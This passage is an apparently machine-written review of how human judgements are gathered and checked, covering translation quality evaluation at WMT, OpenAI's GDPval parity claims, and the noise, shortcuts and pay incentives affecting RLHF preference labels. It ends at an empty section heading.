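Freitag and colleagues applied this method to translations from WMT's 2020 competition. Six professionals worked on each language pair, with three marking each segment (usually a sentence). For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6, also with the document in view. The table gives some results, including the rank WMT's original raters gave each translation.

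| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | | | |
| Human B | 1 of 10 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human, paraphrased | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine by error score | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine by error score | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| *Chinese to English* | | | | |
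| Human B | 9 of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Best machine by error score | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| Worst machine by error score | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters had placed one human translation last in each language pair. For Chinese to English, WMT's ranking correlated negatively with the error-based ranking. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human-written English version instead of the Chinese original. Its English-to-German raters were researchers and translators.

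The two columns of 0–6 ratings give the fairest comparison between the crowd and the professionals, because both groups used the same scale and had the same context. For German, the crowd's ratings of the best and worst translations differed by 0.46 points and the professionals' by 1.84. The crowd rated almost everything near 5. Workers who clicked 5 without reading would produce this pattern, but so would careful workers who did not recognise the errors, so the data can't separate low effort from lack of expertise. Each segment also received three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd. Extra ratings reduce noise but would not correct a general leniency.

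The crowd's ranking of the paraphrased translation suggests that they also relied on a shortcut. Linguists had produced this translation by rewording an existing human one as much as they could, which made it less literal. The crowd ranked it fifth and the professionals third. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. Requiring raters to highlight an error before deducting points makes it harder for them to penalise a translation just for being less literal.

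Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking systems reliably with this method takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Raters also differed in severity. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave scores 26% above the average and the most lenient 29% below it.

### The WMT shared task since 2024

WMT's organisers have not declared translation solved. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here but ...". Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy ...". A test on which every system does well can reveal little about the remaining differences between machines and people.

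WMT now uses a simpler form of error marking, in which annotators highlight errors as major or minor without naming the type. For 2026, it planned to have people compare all submitted systems with one another, instead of first eliminating weak systems automatically (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (2026) describes the resulting data, with 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems.

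Even with this method, people mark different errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human annotation from WMT 2025. The overlap between the errors marked in each round was 0.45, where 1 means identical marks. The overlap between language models and people was lower, at about 0.30.

The reference translations that machines are compared against have changed too. According to WMT, the 2026 references are machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations written from scratch 13.3. The translations written from scratch may have been rougher, or the judge may penalise freer wording, as crowd workers did in 2020.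 The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is not evidence that machines now translate better than people.

### GDPval and professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark extends the comparison to 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet from a set of files. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation then ranked the unlabeled work of the human and the models.

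The graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Microsoft's crowd workers had less than half a minute per sentence. The tasks were also much larger, taking people nearly seven hours each on average.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, when graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the human's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. Their cost analysis lists win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o.

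Counting ties with wins makes 50% a lenient standard for parity. A model with 35% wins, 15% ties and 50% losses would reach it despite losing more often than it won. The margin of error is also larger than you would expect from the number of comparisons. Each model had nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. The 95% margin on the 47.6% would be about 2 points if these were independent, and nearly 7 if all nine verdicts on a task always agreed.

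Two graders agreed 71% of the time. A win against a loss counts as no agreement and a tie against either counts as half, so agreement by chance is still 50% if graders never call a tie. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings. Because the graders had this much time and relevant experience, real differences over what makes work good are more likely to explain the disagreement than haste.

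The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a machine's work might have held it to a different standard. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Graders can see layout at a glance but need more effort to check a calculation, so the two models' ranking could depend on how thorough the graders were.

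Careful grading is expensive. At an hour each, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $94,000 per model at the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used. OpenAI therefore released an automated grader built on GPT-5. Its judgments matched those of human experts 66% of the time, but less often on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

Human graders produced the launch scores, which describe models from 2025 and are therefore a poor guide to current models. A newer score is directly comparable only if experts graded the outputs in the same way. Despite its 66% agreement, the automated grader could still produce a different win rate, because its errors could consistently favour one side.

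### What a parity claim should state

A useful claim of human parity includes who the judges were, what experience they had with the task, what they could see (including the surrounding document and any source files), and what question they answered. It should also include the measured time they spent, since a generous limit doesn't show that anyone used it.

Claims of parity should describe the human work in the same detail, because a professional working from scratch, a professional editing a machine's draft and a hurried contractor can produce very different results. For translation, they should also state the text's original language.

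Finally, a claim of parity should include the largest difference that the test could have missed. In Läubli and colleagues' study, professionals chose the human version in 86 (46%) of the 189 single-sentence accuracy ratings that were not ties. The 95% interval is about 38% to 53%, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for the machine or a slight one for the human.

Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation was much broader than the result of its evaluation. Bilingual crowd workers spent under half a minute on each isolated sentence and judged only its meaning. They scored the system within a few points out of 100 of one commissioned translation. The test used news text, about half of which was originally written in English.

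## Errors in the preference labels used for RLHF

GDPval's graders could spend more than an hour on each comparison because OpenAI needed fewer than 2,000 verdicts per model. Developers train reward models on tens or hundreds of thousands of preference labels, so they usually buy faster and cheaper judgements. A careless judgement also does more lasting harm in RLHF than in an evaluation, because it influences how the model will behave rather than only distorting a score.

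### How developers collect the labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors had detailed instructions and a chat room where researchers answered questions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers.

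Ranking saves time because K answers yield K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers produces 36 preference labels. But one misplaced answer can make several labels wrong. A contractor who carelessly ranks the best of nine answers last gets eight of the 36 labels wrong.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser process at Anthropic. Crowd workers chatted with a model, read two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. They mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. The researchers chose which workers to keep by reading their side of the conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them by label quality. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies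 containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them.

The time spent on each label varies widely. Contractors for *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web, spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They had passed a paid trial lasting a few hours and were paid by the hour, so working slowly did not reduce their pay. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

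Developers also have to decide what to do with near ties. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) told workers to choose "slightly better" when two answers differed by little more than punctuation. About 18% of the labels fell into the "slightly" category, and *AlpacaFarm* treated them as ordinary preferences in training. Bai and colleagues instead discarded every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest level of preference.

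### How often judges agree

Other projects have also reported agreement rates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) collected preferences between summaries. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, paid workers $16 an hour and hired 16 of the 50 people who took its qualifying test, which required at least nine correct choices on ten easy pairs. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, includes a human check on 300 pairs.

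| Project | Year | Judges with each other | Judges with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 72% | 73% |
| Nakano and colleagues | 2021 | 73% | 74% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened contractors | 2022 | 72.6% | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened contractors | 2022 | 77.3% | – |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | – | about 63% |
| *HREF* | 2024 | 67% | – |
| *TaP* | 2025 | almost 80% | – |

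If both answers in a pair are equally likely to win, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to 0.26. Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a project's labelers were less careful, because some pairs are much harder to separate than others. Nakano and colleagues' contractors spent ten minutes on each comparison and still agreed no more than 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors they had screened agreed less often than the ones they hadn't.

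Forced choices also limit how often judges can agree. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), judges who were allowed to call a tie did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. If they had been forced to choose and had picked at random in those cases, two judges who agreed on every other comparison would have matched only about 80% of the time overall. The sample is small, and the two systems may have produced unusually similar answers.

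Some newer datasets report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which has 40,476 comparisons, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. Specialists in science, programming or particular languages labelled more than half of the comparisons.

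A high kappa can also reflect which ratings a team discarded. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each answer, and kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team removed people it did not trust and kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Some of that increase came from selecting ratings that agreed. If five people choose between two options by flipping coins, at least three always match, so keeping the three that agree best would turn guessing into perfect agreement. A five-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used three to five ratings per pair from the same project and found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for which answer people preferred. For another dataset, MultiPref, it was 0.268.

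### Carelessness, difficulty and values

Judges disagree because some are careless, some pairs are hard, and people want different things, and an agreement rate doesn't separate these causes. Suppose two judges agree on 72.6% of pairs. This could happen if every pair has a better answer and each judge misses it 16% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. It could also happen if nobody makes mistakes but opinion is evenly split on 55% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest, since 0.45 + 0.55/2 is also about 0.73.

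Taking the majority of several labels can correct scattered mistakes, but it doesn't help when people are evenly split between two outputs. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It should have risen to about 78% if all the disagreement came from independent errors by judges and researchers, and not at all if it all came from evenly split pairs. So most of the disagreement seems to have been over pairs where most people favoured the same summary.

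The minority were not necessarily careless, since even researchers on the same project, who presumably cared about the result, agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Agreement with researchers also depended on difficulty, ranging from about 65% for the weakest judges on the hardest comparisons to about 85%.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. In the project behind *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset on harmful answers, researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how an assistant should discuss gun control or marijuana. New criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months of training and daily discussion. Some of the early disagreement therefore came from the instructions. But the training also taught annotators to apply the researchers' definition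 of harm, so the higher figure is a weaker measure of the annotators' own views.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often have no true label, so teams test quality by measuring agreement between annotators, which is a poor substitute. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), qualifying tests selected Mechanical Turk workers who agreed well when rating summaries, but these workers were correct no more often than workers picked from the ordinary pool with a statistical method.

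How to interpret a reward model's accuracy also depends on why labelers disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time. If 55% of pairs are toss-ups, no model could do much better. If the disagreement comes from a 16% error rate, a perfect model would match individual labels 84% of the time, and their models were well short of that.

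### What errors do to a reward model

Let P be the chance that a careful judge prefers answer A to answer B, and let e be the chance that a label comes out reversed at random. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then:

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2)

If judges prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time (P = 0.8) and 20% of their labels are then flipped at random (e = 0.2), 68% of the final labels favor the better answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, so the better answer still scores higher, but by almost half as much. Flipping 20% of labels has the same effect as guessing on 40% of them, because half of guesses are right by chance.

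Label errors shrink the reward gap most when one answer is clearly worse. If 99% of careful judges would reject a dangerous answer, the true gap is 4.6, but with 20% of labels flipped, the reward model learns a gap of only 1.35. That is just below 1.39, the largest gap it can learn for any pair at this error rate. As a result, it scores a disastrous answer not much lower than one that most people merely like less.

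Now suppose the judges responsible for the same 40% of labels always pick the longer answer instead of guessing. If the better answer is the shorter one, its share of the labels is:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48

When the better answer is shorter, the reward gap between it and the worse answer becomes −0.08, so the reward model ranks the worse answer first. When the better answer is longer, it wins 88% of comparisons and the model exaggerates its advantage. Between two equally good answers, the longer one wins 70% of the time, and the model scores it 0.85 higher for length alone.

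In general, the ranking reverses when the share of shortcut labels exceeds 1 − 1/(2P), which is 37.5% for P = 0.8 and 17% for P = 0.6. So as models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, fewer shortcut labels are enough to reverse a ranking.

Developers can partly offset random labeling errors, which shrink the difference in reward between better and worse answers. Collecting more labels makes a small difference easier to detect. Developers can also weaken the penalty that normally keeps the language model close to its starting point during training, which partly makes up for differences that are too small. Neither remedy helps when the worse answer gets the higher reward, for example because it is longer, and the language model can easily learn to write longer answers.

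These examples treat each pair separately, whereas a real reward model fits one set of scores to thousands of prompts. Bai and colleagues provide some evidence that random errors partly cancel. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it had learned only from crowd workers. The reward model trained on helpfulness data was also well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% chance of winning, crowd workers chose that answer about 70% of the time. But a model that had learned the crowd's shortcuts would be equally well calibrated.

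Real differences in taste can have a similar effect to carelessness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the models to learn superficial features such as text formatting. If half of the judges want detail and half want brevity, their labels cancel out, and any feature that happens to correlate with what is left of the signal gains influence.

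### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone works as such a shortcut. They had five language models summarise articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used a hidden instruction to tell the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowd workers looked for errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each of five styles.

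| Style | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers flagged errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors twice as often in the assertive answers. Even if everything the workers flagged was a real error, they caught only 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. The researchers' samples are small, so assertive answers may not contain more errors than cautious ones, but the evidence that the workers missed errors is much stronger.

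Conventional checks would not have identified these workers as careless. In an earlier round of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt, and workers rated them lower than the alternative over 97% of the time. Workers could spot an off-topic answer at a glance, but they had to look up facts to check them. Hosking and colleagues told them to use Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for two answers. At the median rate of pay, this implies under three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

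Workers also let a general impression influence specific judgements. They marked the mismatched answers as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

Workers who rated overall quality gave factual errors little weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, although this may be because good answers sound more confident. When workers checked for errors before giving an overall score, the score reflected those errors more closely. An error checklist is therefore a simple way to improve ratings, but it can't help with errors that workers fail to find.

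If judges reward confidence, RLHF should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differ in many other ways.

Bai and colleagues' reward model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness and honesty, it preferred a misleading but sophisticated-sounding answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it chose a fluent explanation of the Electoral College that gave the wrong number of electors over an admission of not knowing how American presidential elections work. Researchers had written these answers by hand, so they were unlike the text the reward model was trained on, and it might have misjudged other kinds of unfamiliar text as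 well.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

All these calculations assume that a careful judge has a preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators have none. Its tests rely on consistency, since someone with a settled opinion should give the same rating on another day, when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and when two answers swap places. They should also take similar positions on items that involve the same value. These tests would not catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the researchers did not intend.

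Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. They counted an inconsistency whenever one person's ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

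The PRISM figure is unreliable. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same thresholds to a larger pool of 43,933 pairs and find 55% inconsistent. When they require identical prompts and replies, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs drop out, so some of the differences in rating may have been justified.

The strictest test left 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to an identical reply from the same model on separate occasions. One person scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no opinion but answered anyway. They classed 14 as opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

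Low effort could explain many of the 25 cases just as well. The classification counts a rating as careless mainly when someone gives a high score to an obviously bad reply, while someone who drags the slider to a random point for a good greeting is counted as having no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, but they give no figures. They also argue that inattention would not vary with the type of content, but it might, because people trying to save effort are likely to put the least into items that seem pointless, such as greetings.

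PluriHarms offers better evidence. Three pairs of requests had, in the researchers' view, the same meaning in different words:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

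The Goldman Sachs pair works as a rough manipulation check. If many people had been clicking blindly, they would have contradicted themselves on this pair too, so blind clicking probably explains no more than about a fifth of the contradictions on the other two pairs. This check does not rule out skimming, because anyone can see at a glance that a question about an executive's degree is harmless.

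For the app, individual ratings moved in both directions and the averages barely changed, which fits either skimming or unsettled opinions. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, so the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. Random clicking would not cause that, but skimming for alarming phrases might, and so might a considered view that the first request was worse because it mentioned ignoring alarms. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

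These results make blind guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the inconsistency, but they cannot show whether annotators thought too little or had no opinion. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some annotators more time or an incentive to be careful. If those annotators' repeated ratings became more consistent, the original problem would have been too little effort.

### What the 18.6% figure measures

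Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this result. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

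Next they split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five. They labeled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half labeled 17 prompts differently from panels drawn from all annotators, and panels from the less consistent half labeled 11 differently. The paper does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

A rater can be consistent and still have a high ratio. For example, someone might rate a question about recognising child abuse at 0 and a request for ways to groom children at 100. These ratings vary widely within one theme, but for good reason. Filtering by this ratio could remove people who draw careful distinctions and keep those who react only to the topic.

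The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. The abstract presents this as the effect of filtering, but it is the difference between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings. A developer who did this would still have a stricter set of judges, and therefore a different standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

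Their proposal for routine checks is more modest and easier to defend. Developers would show each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. On a $5,000 job, repeating 5% of the items would cost $250. The repeats would separate stable differences of opinion from noise, but wouldn't show whether the noise came from carelessness or indecision.

### Stress and fatigue

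A rater's judgments may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressed or distressed raters come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a particular reply by δ, the overall chance of that reply being chosen rises by f × δ.

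In one example, 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, so an even preference becomes 53% to 47%. This creates a reward gap of 0.12 between the two replies. Under standard assumptions about RLHF, the gap multiplies the odds of the trained model giving the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, this bias of three percentage points more than triples the odds.

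Hiring more raters may help less than it seems to. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters.

The algebra is sound, but it applies to any bias in one direction, and the values of f, δ and the correlation are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure raters or models. Their evidence that the work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and they say there is little direct evidence about preference ranking. Fatigue also may not produce the bias they describe. Tired judges might start to favour comforting replies, which would shift the ranking, but they might instead guess more often, which would only shrink the gaps between replies.

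The proposed audit would examine models instead of raters. It would collect at least five replies from every model to each of 200 prompts on subjects such as grief, loneliness and neutral facts, and measure features such as how early a reply offers validation. The planned pilot compares three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model whose newly generated preference pairs were labelled partly by GPT-4o. A difference between the versions might show that the measurements work, but not that human stress caused the difference. Testing the hypothesis itself requires records of individual raters over time, or an experiment that varies their working conditions.

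### Workers who ask a chatbot

Workers can avoid the effort of comparing two answers by pasting both into a chatbot and copying its verdict. Retraction Watch described survey responses from Mechanical Turk that probably did not come from humans, which suggests that some workers already automate their tasks. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had to exclude people who used AI to write their explanations of which literary excerpt was better. Neither result shows how often this happens in preference labelling, where workers can submit a copied verdict with a single click and leave no text to examine.

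Agreement checks would tend to reward workers who copy a chatbot's answers. In the *TaP* comparison, language models agreed with each other over 90% of the time, while people agreed almost 80% of the time. Workers who copied chatbots would therefore agree with each other unusually often and look reliable. *AlpacaFarm* reports dismissing one annotator whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This is a reasonable way to catch random clicking, but a worker who copied GPT-4 would have passed easily.

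Labels copied from a chatbot may be no worse than human ones. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents*, an automated score favoured the same answer as the human judge in 41 of the 57 comparisons where the judge had a preference (72%), which is about as often as people agree with each other. But chatbots share errors, so copied labels behave more like the shortcut in the length example than like random flips. A developer who pays for human judgement to correct a model's biases may instead get labels that contain the same biases. Repeated items would seldom reveal this, because a chatbot tends to give the same verdict twice.

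## Paying and checking preference annotators

A developer sees the same click whether an annotator compared two outputs carefully, copied a verdict or flipped a coin. Only the careful comparison takes much time and thought, so an annotator who earns the same fee either way has a reason to skip it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here, the developer) pays an agent (the annotator) for effort that the principal cannot see.

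Employers often judge workers' effort by inspecting the finished work, but a preference label often has no right answer, so an unexpected one may be honest. Developers also can't tell from the trained model who was careless, because they pool labels from many annotators and often add AI-generated data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how a company could measure an annotator's care and how it should use that measurement to set pay.

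### Expert checks and repeated items

In one model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. When judging carefully, the annotator picks answer A with probability p, the share of people who would prefer A.

The usual way to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the two agree. The chance of agreement on an item is:

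1/2 + c·η/2

Here c measures how closely the annotator's and the expert's preferences line up. It is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), where p_e is the expert's chance of picking A. Suppose that on every item both favour the same answer and each picks it 80% of the time. Then c is 0.36, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time, while one who is careful on only 80% of items agrees 64.4% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 1,900 expert labels.

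An ideal test that knew the true preference probabilities would need fewer labels. But Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three of four real preference datasets, even this test would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator, because most pairs were close calls. A company that can afford that much expert time could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, though it would then have to check their work too.

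Their alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the annotator unknowingly labels some items twice. The chance that the two labels match is:

1/2 + (1 − δ)·η/2

A careful annotator changes their mind with probability δ/2. If δ is 0.02, as in the team's contract simulations, an annotator who is always careful is consistent 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items is consistent 89% of the time. About 50 repeated items are then enough to tell them apart with roughly the same total error. Differences in taste no longer interfere, because the check compares each annotator only with themselves.

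This advantage depends on careful people having stable preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues give some reason to doubt. If careful annotators reversed 20% of their own labels, δ would be 0.4 and the check would need about 530 repeats. The advantage also depends on the model's assumption that careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, as is someone who recognises a repeated item and remembers what they clicked, so a company that paid for consistency would reward both.

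### Bonus or sliding scale

To study pay, Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that each extra bit of care is at least as burdensome to the annotator as the last, and that annotators are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain $10 to an even chance of $20. The company sets the pay rule, and the annotator then chooses the η that is best for them. The benchmark is what the company would gain if it could see η directly.

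Under a binary contract, the annotator gets a base fee plus a bonus for passing enough of n checks. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. In the main result, the company's shortfall from the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear contract, and no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the binary contract.

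The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort in response to it. With many checks, someone scoring well above the pass mark can work less hard and still be almost certain of getting the bonus. They therefore tend to reduce their effort until their score is closer to the mark, where luck matters more, and risk-averse annotators want extra pay for taking that risk.

These rates describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show that a bonus is worse with only ten checks. The result also assumes the company knows a lot about the annotator's preferences. If annotators are indifferent to risk and the company can set any payment, the right linear contract reaches the benchmark with a single check. The team tested the contracts in simulations, not on workers.

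### Which golden questions, and how many

Nearly the same team analysed golden questions in a companion paper. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator's commitment by a number θ. In one version of the model, θ runs from 0 to 1 and enters the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r_A − r_B))

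A fully committed annotator has θ = 1, and one who guesses has θ = 0. When the answers' scores differ by 2, the committed annotator picks the better one 88% of the time, and one with θ = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. The company estimates θ from the golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

If annotators' effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when annotators adjust their effort to the test, a contract can make this variance shrink at the rate 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, and that no contract achieving the desired effort can guarantee a faster rate. The proof makes similar assumptions about effort and risk, and covers a broad family of probability models.

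The paper draws two practical rules from the theory. A golden question should look like the ordinary items, and it should have a near-certain answer, since a wrong answer to a 50/50 question doesn't reveal carelessness. The paper recommends using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. This number is a practical judgement, because the theorem gives only a rate.

A small example shows why both certainty and quantity matter. Suppose a bonus requires at least 8 right answers out of 10. A careful annotator gets each question right with probability 0.9, and a guesser with probability 0.5. Adding the chances of exactly 8, 9 and 10 right answers gives:

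- careful annotator: 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930
- guesser: (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.055

The careful annotator passes 93% of the time and the guesser about 5%. If the questions are harder, so that careful annotators get only 70% right, they pass 38% of the time, while the guesser's chance is unchanged. Being careful then raises the chance of a bonus by 33 percentage points instead of 88, so the bonus would have to be about 2.7 times as large to justify the same effort. Lowering the pass mark to 6 lets 85% of careful annotators pass, but also 38% of guessers. Asking more questions works better. With 55 of the harder questions and a pass mark of 34, careful annotators again pass about 93% of the time and guessers about 5%.

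Liu, Cai and colleagues choose golden questions by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with the recorded preferences for more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs by certainty. But these pairs may also be obvious to a half-attentive person. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers almost always marked down answers to the wrong prompt but missed most factual errors in assertive answers. A reward model that has learned to favour length may also be most certain about pairs in which the longer answer is preferred, and annotators who use length as a shortcut would pass those questions. Developers could include pairs in which the shorter or less confident answer is clearly better.

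The team also ran an experiment with 90 Prolific workers, who chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base fee. For 45 workers, the golden questions looked like ordinary items. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying them as attention checks and giving the response to select.

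| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good annotators from bad ones by 11 points and the announced questions by 7. With 45 people per group and seven pairs each, that four-point difference could easily be due to chance. One announced check also told workers to select a response recommending hurtful posts about an ex-partner, although their task was to select the safer response, so a worker could fail the check by following the task instructions. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

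### When extra pay improves the work

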